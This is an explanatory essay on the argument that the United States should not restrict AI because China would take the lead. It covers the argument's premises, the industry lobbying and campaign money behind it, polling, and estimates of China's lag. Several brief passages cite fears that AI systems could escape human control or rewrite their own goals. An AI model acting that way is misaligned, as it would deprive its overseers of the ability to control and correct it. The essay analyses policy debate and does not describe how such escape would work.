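# Appeals to national rivalry in the debate over restricting AI

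## What the rivalry argument claims

The rivalry argument is the claim that a country should not restrict artificial intelligence (AI) at home because a rival country would then take the lead. In the United States, the rival is nearly always China. A restriction here means any binding limit on building, releasing or using AI, from a requirement to report on safety to a halt on training new systems.

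In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems and that attackers could use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in public. President Trump answered with the rivalry argument the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

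Trump also dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. Johnson, however, accepted that AI requires "some guardrails, some safety measures", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Part of the argument's appeal is that a person can believe AI is dangerous and still oppose limits on it, if they think a Chinese lead would be more dangerous.

### Models, chips and the power to restrict them

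Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running huge quantities of data through advanced chips, and people in the field call this computing power compute. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. The lead is the number of months by which Chinese models trail the best American ones, about six or seven by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

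Congress, the president and the states can all restrict AI in the United States. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but the next president can cancel the order. Joe Biden used one to impose basic safety reporting on AI companies, and Trump rescinded it on taking office in 2025. States can pass their own laws unless a federal law overrides them, which is called preemption. In November 2025, Trump demanded preemption through "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes and warned that China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025) reports that Congress had considered a conditional version earlier that year, which would have required states to give up regulating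 AI for ten years to receive certain federal money for AI infrastructure, but legislators dropped the clause at the last minute.

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to other countries. Under a Commerce Department rule from November 2026, companies that run data centers in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) would need an American license before exporting advanced AI chips to customers. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that the rule was meant to keep China from using American-designed processors offshore. Export controls restrict American sellers too, and people defend them by pointing to the same rival.

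Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a follower copy some of a leader's progress cheaply. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation ties the follower's speed to the leader's, because Chinese companies have less to copy if American companies release less.

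### Four premises and a conclusion

People who make the rivalry argument seldom set it out in full. Written as a chain of reasoning, it has four premises:

1. China has the means and the aim to lead in AI.
2. China would not hold back if the United States did.
3. Restrictions would cost the United States enough speed to lose the lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms that the restrictions prevent.

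The conclusion is that the United States should not restrict AI. The premises, in order, will be called ambition, restraint, cost and stakes.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave one of the boldest versions of the argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party means to spread its AI wherever it already supplies 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or offers apps such as TikTok. His remedy was to let the big AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can", though without government protection from competitors. The essay closed with "We win, they lose" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Andreessen conceded that AI makes cybercrime easier, but expected AI to supply the defense as well. This matters for the stakes premise,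 since someone who expects technology to deal with the harms has few left to weigh against a Chinese victory. A month later, he remarked that conversations about AI policy in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*).

Two years later the argument was government policy. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, declared the United States to be "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. They compared the contest to the space race and concluded that private companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" and that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at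 this early stage". Most of this supports the stakes premise. The officials offered less support for the cost premise, asserting that regulation is a burden without estimating how many months of the lead any particular rule would use up.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has tried to fill that gap with the example of Europe. In the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said America should "outrace" China in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He explained his reasoning at two public events that September, as reported in the committee's *We Must Do Both*. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, that Washington then took a light touch with the internet while Europe required prior approval, and that the American economy is now more than 50% larger.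 This is suggestive evidence at best for the cost premise. Cruz himself credited the shale oil and gas boom as well as technology, and a comparison of two continents over thirty years cannot isolate the effect of one kind of rule, let alone predict the effect of a new one.

Cruz describes the stakes in terms of values more than money. He argues that the country that leads in AI will shape how others use it, so a Chinese victory risks "an order built on surveillance and coercion", as he put it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*. Vice President JD Vance warned more starkly that if America paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China).

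Proponents say the least about the restraint premise, perhaps because it seems obvious to them. But Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, stated it: "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay from Navigating AI Risks that argues the other side, quotes him.

At its strongest, the argument does not require certainty that a restriction would lose the lead. Let *V* be how bad a Chinese lead would be, *p* the amount by which a given restriction raises the chance of one, and *H* the harm that the restriction prevents. The case against the restriction then succeeds when

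*p* × *V* > *H*.

This explains why people use the argument even against small rules. Cruz has called the race "existential" for the American economy and American values. If *V* is that large, a tiny *p* is enough to justify opposing a reporting duty that would set a company back only a few days. But the same arithmetic can also support restrictions. Arbel and Tokson count human extinction among the possible harms of racing, and if a restriction lowers that risk even slightly, *H* is enormous as well. And *p* may be zero, or even negative if clear rules make customers more willing to adopt AI, as Navigating AI Risks maintains.

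Other writers divide the argument differently. Navigating AI Risks reduces it to two variables, whether regulation slows innovation and whether the American lead is safe. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds three assumptions: that faster progress produces a durable lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that speed without safeguards improves national security on balance. Abiri's point about durability belongs under the stakes premise, because a lead that vanishes in months is worth much less than one that lasts. Neither scheme makes China's willingness to hold back a main heading. It should be one, because an agreement between the two countries would change that premise without changing the others.

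### Neighboring ideas

The rivalry argument opposes restrictions on AI on the grounds that the United States and China are competing in it. Saying that they compete is only a description, and people who accept it disagree about what to do. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", which is close to the purest form of the stakes premise. Yet while preparing AI legislation in 2023, he also said "we've got to make sure there's safety and protection".

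Race framing goes a little beyond description by treating AI development as a contest that one country will win, as the White House did when it compared AI to the space race. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. The rivalry argument doesn't strictly need a finish line, since a temporary lead might still be worth something. But a finish line makes the premise about stakes far easier to believe, because the loser then loses permanently.

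An arms race in the military sense is narrower. Two states build weapons because each fears the other's, and both may end up less safe, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had weapons in mind when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. The rivalry argument is persuasive partly because of such fears, but speakers also apply it to civilian rules unrelated to weapons. An arms race can also be a reason for restrictions, since states have often responded to arms races with arms control.

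AI nationalism, a term that the British investor Ian Hogarth popularized in a 2018 essay, is a country's wish to own and control its AI industry. A government can have that wish and still regulate AI heavily. The European Commission has committed to making Europe a global leader in AI, as Abiri notes, and the European Union also has a broad AI law. France supports its own AI start-ups, especially those working on language technology, and people can approve of that support without believing that China is about to win an AI race.

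### Three strengths of conclusion

"Do not restrict AI" can mean at least three things, and speakers often move between them without notice.

Taken literally, the argument rules out all restrictions. Trump came close to this position in September 2026, when he posted on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His position in a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that November is less clear, because news outlets differ on one word. *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation", which would leave room for American rules. Business Standard has "robust regulation", which would leave much less room for them. Both outlets report that he added that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

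A more moderate conclusion is that governments should avoid only those restrictions that slow frontier AI development. Altman asked the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The White House similarly promised in its plan not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". How much regulation this allows depends on who decides which laws are prudent, and the plan would have federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award funding.

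The most modest conclusion is that the United States should not halt alone. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Vance's warning about enslavement is also an argument for this conclusion. It is the most alarming of the quotations above, but it was about a pause, so even if it is correct, it is not an argument for or against having companies report accidents.

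The four premises may well support this modest conclusion without supporting the literal one, "no restrictions at all". This is mostly because the premise that restrictions would slow development enough to lose the lead could be true of only some restrictions. In that case, it rules those out and leaves the rest to be judged on their ordinary benefits and drawbacks. To reach the literal conclusion, one would have to show that every rule, however light, slows development enough to matter, or that the stakes are so high that any slowdown matters. Johnson's CNN interview shows how easily a speaker can pass from one conclusion to the other. He rejected a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, then gave the same reason against an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI, though such a session might have produced something much milder.

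On voluntary slowdowns, David Sacks, who had signed the Action Plan, answered Amodei and Altman with "go ahead" and wrote that he supported their decision if their unreleased models were frightening enough. Taken at face value, this reply is hard to reconcile with the belief that any lost time helps China, because a company that slows down by choice loses as much time as one that slows down by law. But Sacks may have been calling a bluff, since he also accused the companies of worrying about lawsuits.

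### The argument against three restrictions

The differences are easier to see with specific rules, such as a requirement that frontier developers publish a safety plan, a ban on sexual deepfakes (fake intimate images of real people), and a halt on training large models.

**A duty to publish a safety plan.** Congress could require each frontier developer to publish how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it would do if it found them. Even if China's ambitions are everything Andreessen feared, they count against this rule only if it slows developers down. Navigating AI Risks expected reporting and transparency duties to have "a minimal impact" on the pace of research, and added that China already had such requirements. If so, the restraint premise is doubtful here too. The writers favor regulation and did not measure the impact, but their expectation is plausible because writing a plan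 takes some employees' time but does not stop the chips from running.

Defenders of the rivalry argument have a better reply when they point to the combined burden of many rules. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that state initiatives "could impose burdensome compliance requirements" and so weaken the country's competitiveness and security. Fifty different safety plans would be a nuisance, but that is a reason to replace fifty duties with one federal duty, not to have none. A second reply is that disclosure leads to further rules. Supporters of disclosure can hardly deny this, since Navigating AI Risks lists as a benefit that better-informed lawmakers can write better-targeted restrictions. Whether that is a danger or an advantage depends on the restrictions that follow, each of which would need to be judged separately.

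The rivalry argument provides almost no reason to oppose a ban on sexual deepfakes. A company can train the most capable model in the world without letting anyone use it to make fake nudes of their classmates, so the ban would barely slow frontier development, and there is no lost lead to weigh against the harm. China has its own rules on deepfakes, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Only the ambition premise remains, and it is not a reason to oppose the ban by itself.

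American politicians who use the rivalry argument have acted accordingly. Cruz wrote the Take It Down Act with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. It gives victims of such images a right to have platforms remove them, and Cruz has called it "the only law in modern times regulating AI". He took credit for it in the same week that he said of the contest with China, "We cannot lose that race". The Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), praises the act and calls for more action against deepfakes. These positions don't contradict each other, but they do mean that neither Cruz nor the plan endorses the literal conclusion, even if some of their sentences suggest otherwise.

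**A halt on training large models.** Suppose Congress banned training runs above a certain amount of compute for two years. All four premises matter here. With a lead of six or seven months, a two-year halt on one side would use up the advantage several times over if Chinese developers kept their present pace. They might not manage to, since they would have fewer new American models to learn from, but the cost premise is at least plausible here, unlike in the case of the safety plan. The restraint premise also has some support. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered the American calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount", though Gao was open to limits on systems that might exceed their design or rewrite their own goals.

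The stakes premise is harder to judge for a halt. Of the three rules, a halt would sacrifice the most, but its supporters also propose it to prevent the largest harms, including the loss of human control over AI. In the notation above, both *p* × *V* and *H* are large, and the form of the argument does not establish which is larger. People who think advanced AI is unlikely to escape control will find the rivalry argument decisive, while those who think it likely will doubt that it matters much which country develops it first. Both groups could still agree that the objection about restraint would not apply to a halt that included China and that each side could verify.

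## Who makes the argument, and how the public receives it

American technology companies were appealing to national rivalry several years before frontier AI models existed, at first to defend social networks and the collection of personal data. Defense contractors, investors, former officials and senators of both parties have since used the same argument to ask for very different things.

### From social networks to AI

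In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the coming contest would matter at least as much as the space race.

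Mark Zuckerberg made the argument to the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If American firms could not innovate in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". An Associated Press photographer also photographed his private notes for the hearing. In case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, they included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes the notes in its history of the race argument. Zuckerberg was resisting consent rules for facial recognition and the breakup of his company, neither of which has much to do with the dangers of advanced AI.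 But both arguments rest on the premise that an American rule would give ground to Chinese firms.

In 2021 members of Congress proposed several bills to limit the power of the largest platforms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, responded with a white paper on national security, arguing that one bill could force American platforms to share data with foreign companies and that another would curb mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Both claims concern particular rules, so a legislator can check them against the text of the bills. Former senior defense officials followed with a similarly worded letter. Politico then found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to.

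The argument also appeared in debates about privacy. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce said that a proposed federal privacy law could hinder American companies in "a global race with China to lead the world in AI". This kind of claim depends on the assumption that Chinese companies face few rules. Sheryl Sandberg, then Zuckerberg's deputy, had made that assumption explicit in 2019 when she said that China's technology companies were "not going to be broken up". But as the AI Now Institute points out, China soon tightened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and built up a body of data protection law. The institute does not say that these laws are adequate or reliably enforced, and some scholars read the antitrust cases as the state reasserting control over private firms. Even so, these changes made it hard for American companies to claim that their Chinese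 competitors were unregulated.

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt and including other industry figures. In their final report in 2021, the commissioners wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They recommended a five-fold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. They also wrote that the concentration of the AI industry threatened American competitiveness, partly because start-ups could not afford the compute. In an executive order that July, President Biden similarly called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies. Politicians could thus cite competition with China as a reason either to break up Facebook or to leave it alone.

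The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt and another of its leaders, Ylli Bajraktari, then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project with private money and much the same goals. The new group warned that the United States was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" the contest. It recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI. The AI Now Institute complains that the group did not explain what these approaches were or how they would work.

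Sources disagree about whether industry or government has done more to spread the race story. In a later account, the AI Now Institute attributes its use since the mid-2010s primarily to people with industry motives who wanted to fend off regulation. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, instead attributes the cold war framing largely to officials and policy pundits, who see AI's military uses as central to national security, and it presents commercial interest as one of the critics' charges. Schmidt would fit either account. The two accounts also cover partly different subjects, since AI Now follows the argument into fights over regulation and the review covers the whole comparison with the Soviet Union.

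### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined how people talked about AI at six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, grouped passages of their testimony by theme, and noted assumptions that speakers seemed to share. Industry witnesses kept returning to three beliefs, which senators often repeated: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are promoting the country's values and interests by building it.

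Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism", using the term more broadly than Hogarth does. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" that would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators to balance security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens open societies.

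Of these, only Dally's remark comes close to the rivalry argument, because only Dally suggested that caution could erode the lead. Montgomery was talking about innovation in general. Coons's worry is compatible with a good deal of regulation, and addressing it might even require some.

Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia, warned the senators against adopting "regulations that China has put in place", arguing that a state-driven approach seriously harms the public. He presented China as an over-regulated country that America should not copy, whereas Zuckerberg and Schmidt presented it as a lightly regulated one that America must not fall behind. Both descriptions were used to argue for light regulation. They could both be true if China controls the output of its AI products but leaves their development fairly free. A speaker would need to argue that, though, and a listener who hears only "China"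 may not notice that the two descriptions conflict.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence. Leach alone coded the testimony and gives representative examples without counting how often each theme came up, so readers can't tell how much of the fifteen hours concerned national rivalry. Leach says that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and at one point counts ten of sixteen as industry representatives, but the paper lists twenty-one witnesses. Eight of those have a purely industry affiliation, and about five more have past or partial ties. Leach also says that industry witnesses laid out the national theme before senators took it up. The quotations don't establish that order, since Coons spoke at the first hearing, while Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Senators may well have had the idea before the hearings.

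### What companies ask for in China's name

Liu's article draws on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. The four traced how the technology industry has used the race story to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu discloses that the foundation Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder and also pays for the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The evidence in the article consists of public statements, set beside what each speaker was asking for and stood to gain. Some of the clearest cases are these:

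| Speaker | Claim about the rivalry | Request | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp, Palantir | "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI" | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Defense contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was outspending the United States on AI by three to one | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | A $249 million defense deal in 2022 |
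| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Looser export controls | Sells the chips |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" | Tighter export controls | Competes with Chinese developers who need the chips |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | "the free world's very survival is at stake" | A trillion-dollar expansion of compute and power supply | Runs a fund of over $1.5 billion, invested largely in chips, data centers and energy |

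Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, but they draw opposite conclusions about selling chips to China. Each company's conclusion suits its interests. The companies may have chosen their arguments for that reason, but the pattern could also arise because sincere people end up working at companies whose strategy they believe in. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

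The statements are also weaker evidence of what companies achieved than of what they said. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Karp and Wang were pressing for more. But defense officials had their own reasons to want the increase. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper was already warning of China's ambitions as he urged technology companies to work with the military.

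In early 2025, the White House invited comments on what became the AI Action Plan. Abiri quotes the responses of three leading developers. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Anthropic supported the White House's effort "as China advances its efforts to build powerful dual-use AI systems", meaning systems with both civilian and military uses.

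All three companies accepted that there was a contest, but OpenAI emphasized it most. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that it tied the country to every policy proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centers, more use of AI by the government, fewer copyright limits on training data, and relief from state laws it had called burdensome. Faster construction would plausibly help preserve the lead over China, because data centers supply compute. The copyright request is more debatable, because paying authors would cost OpenAI money but might not slow it down. Readers therefore have to judge separately how much each proposal matters to the lead.

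Anthropic favors some restrictions while fully accepting the premise that whichever side builds powerful AI first could gain a decisive advantage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has done as much as almost anyone to popularize that idea. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of democracies scale up quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for moving toward democracy. He has also cited China's progress to argue for limits on chip exports, and his 2026 call for a slowdown included Anthropic. Opponents of these measures can repeat his account of the stakes without mentioning the restrictions he supports.

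### Campaign groups and their money

Companies have also paid to put the argument before voters. In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, paid for a website urging Californians to write to their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, when Congress was considering a ten-year limit on state AI laws, advertisements supporting the limit included the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". Arbel and Tokson quote a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race.

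The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about protecting "America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". His argument, like OpenAI's complaint about state laws, supports a single national rule at least as well as it supports having no rule.

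Larger sums have gone into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs, one focused on AI policy in California. About a year after Brockman helped found Leading the Future, however, his colleague Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

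These totals are what the groups raised for all purposes. They do not show how much the groups spent on messages about China, or whether those messages changed any votes. A group that wants to elect friendly candidates may spend its money on whatever issue sways voters in a particular district, even if that issue is not AI.

Some of the people who now decide federal policy came from the same circle of companies and investors. Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI before joining the administration, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. The gifts were small for the companies and a small share of the fund's record $239 million. The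 career links probably matter more, because an official who has spent years among AI investors may already share their view of the race.

### What a financial motive proves

In the terms used earlier, a restriction is a mistake if *p* × *V* is greater than *H*. That comparison does not depend on who makes the argument, so showing that a speaker profits from making it does not refute it. If a safety rule would make the United States lose its lead, that would be true even if only a paid lobbyist said it.

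A motive does affect how much a listener should learn from hearing the claim. The listener's odds that it is true change according to

odds after = odds before × P(speaker says it, if true) / P(speaker says it, if false).

Suppose a lobbyist would say "this bill helps China" about nine in ten of the costly bills that do help China, and about nine in ten of the costly bills that don't. The statement is then not evidence either way, and the listener needs other evidence to judge the claim. People who dismiss an argument because Meta paid for it mistakenly treat the funding as evidence that the argument is false. A claim that goes against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence, since few people would make it if they thought it was false. When the heads of AI companies say their own products should come more slowly, that is some evidence that they should, though weaker evidence if Sacks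 is right that they were worried about lawsuits.

Checking is especially worthwhile when the speaker knows more than the listener. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information, and a narrow interest in competitive policies, exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies do have privileged information, such as how long a safety test takes, so a senator can't ignore them. But a senator can ask how many weeks the test takes, and a company with a real case should be able to answer.

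In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) One official who looked into the claim later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. This is one official's judgment and does not settle what Altman believed at the time, but intelligence officials were well placed to investigate whether the project existed.

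The industry's critics deserve the same scrutiny. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Under its old name, it focused on global catastrophic risks and funded CSET and RAND, two research organizations that Transformer lists among the influences on Biden's China policy. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. So it has helped pay for some of the people who shaped the race story that Transformer criticizes, and it has close links with one company in the dispute. These ties don't make Liu's quotations inaccurate, and anyone can check most of them in hearings, essays and advertisements. The article's larger conclusion, that Silicon Valley has overstated the race, depends on evidence about China itself.

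### The charge of spreading Chinese propaganda

Supporters of the race argument question their opponents' motives in turn. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Kelly, of the American Edge Project, said Chinese propagandists were "running a co-ordinated push to convince Americans to stop building data centers", and that lawmakers such as Sanders were "walking right into it" by asking for more regulation.

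Kelly's charge contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people working for the Chinese government are trying to turn Americans against data centers. This may be true, since governments do run such campaigns. To establish it, an investigator would trace accounts and payments to their source. The second claim is that the campaign has contributed to American opposition. Testing this would also require finding out how many real people saw the posts, and whether their opinions changed afterward or they had already opposed data centers. If nobody read the posts, the campaign could exist without explaining why Sanders or anyone else wants regulation.

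Even proof of both claims would not change the case for regulation. If a Chinese official and an American senator both say that a data center will raise electricity bills, their agreement doesn't affect whether it will. Kelly's charge has the same weakness as dismissing his own argument because Meta funds him. Such a charge can be a good reason to check a statistic from an anonymous account, but Sanders spoke in public beside scientists whose names and nationality were known.

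The accusation can also make it harder to negotiate a restriction that covers both countries. Americans would have to talk to Chinese officials and scientists, and politicians may avoid such talks if they expect to be called dupes for attending. The administration has been inconsistent about working with China on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. At about the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official discussions on AI, with Bessent leading them.

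### What polls say about AI and the race

The argument has a reputation in Washington for working. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described what she called an open secret there: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." AI is unpopular with the wider public, which gives its promoters a reason to look for an argument that does not depend on people liking it.

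Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article from the autumn of 2026, cites several polls from that year. In Pew results published in March, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found in the spring that 71% opposed building AI data centers in their area. In a Quinnipiac poll, people earning $200,000 or more were the only income group that thought AI did more good than bad in daily life. Three in four respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 80% in a Harris poll wanted the government to pay for programs to help workers change jobs.

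The article concludes that executives and officials use the "China threat" as a performance to justify an unpopular program. The polls support the claim that the program is unpopular, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the performance succeeds, because in none of the questions, as the article reports them, did people have to weigh safety against falling behind China. A person can tell Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies are careless and still oppose a slowdown for fear of China, which is close to Speaker Johnson's position.

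To measure the pull of the rivalry argument, a survey would need to ask about both sides at once, for instance whether the government should require safety tests even if this let Chinese companies catch up by several months. The wording would matter a great deal. The phrase "even if China wins" presupposes that the tests would put China ahead, while "even if it takes longer" leaves China out, and the same respondent might answer yes to one and no to the other. An experiment could partly address this by asking everyone in a sample the same question but adding a sentence about China for a randomly chosen half. The difference between the two halves would show how far mentioning a rival moves opinion on a given rule, though not how long the effect lasts once people hear the other side.

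The Gallup result is probably the hardest of these for the industry to answer with an appeal to China, because someone can believe that America needs more compute than China and still want the data center built in another county. In Box Elder County, Utah, for example, residents are fighting a project planned by the businessman and television personality Kevin O'Leary. Any gain in the contest with China would be spread over the whole country, while these residents would live near the construction.

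## How large China's AI effort is and what it aims at

The first premise of the rivalry argument is that China can lead in AI and aims to. These are separate claims, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. A country could have an enormous AI industry and mainly want better factories, or it could want to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and lack the chips.

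### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI estimates the American lead with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many different tests into one score. Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

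Converting scores into months takes some judgment. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on November 6, 2025 and scored about 145. The first American model to pass that score was OpenAI's o3, released in April, which makes the gap nearly seven months. Measuring the gap in points first gives a shorter time. The best American model on that day, GPT-5 Pro, was about five points ahead, and Epoch AI estimates that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a five-point gap is about four and a half months.

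The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the discrepancy. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so there is seldom an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. An analyst has to use the American model with the next higher or next lower score, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores, which scaling01 prefers. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 143 to 147, or about three and a half months of progress at the usual rate, so an estimate of "seven months" is not accurate to the nearest month.

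Most 2026 estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones fall between four and nine months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and thought the gap was widening, though another index showed it holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap had narrowed. It put the leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI's 2026 average for open-weight models across all subjects was four months, but in cybersecurity the best open-weight model trailed by six or seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The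 Epoch Brief*.

The latest overall figure for China's lag behind the United States in AI is six and a half months, from 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. That figure may soon be out of date, since Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate of up to nine months as American curbs on chip rental and distillation take effect.

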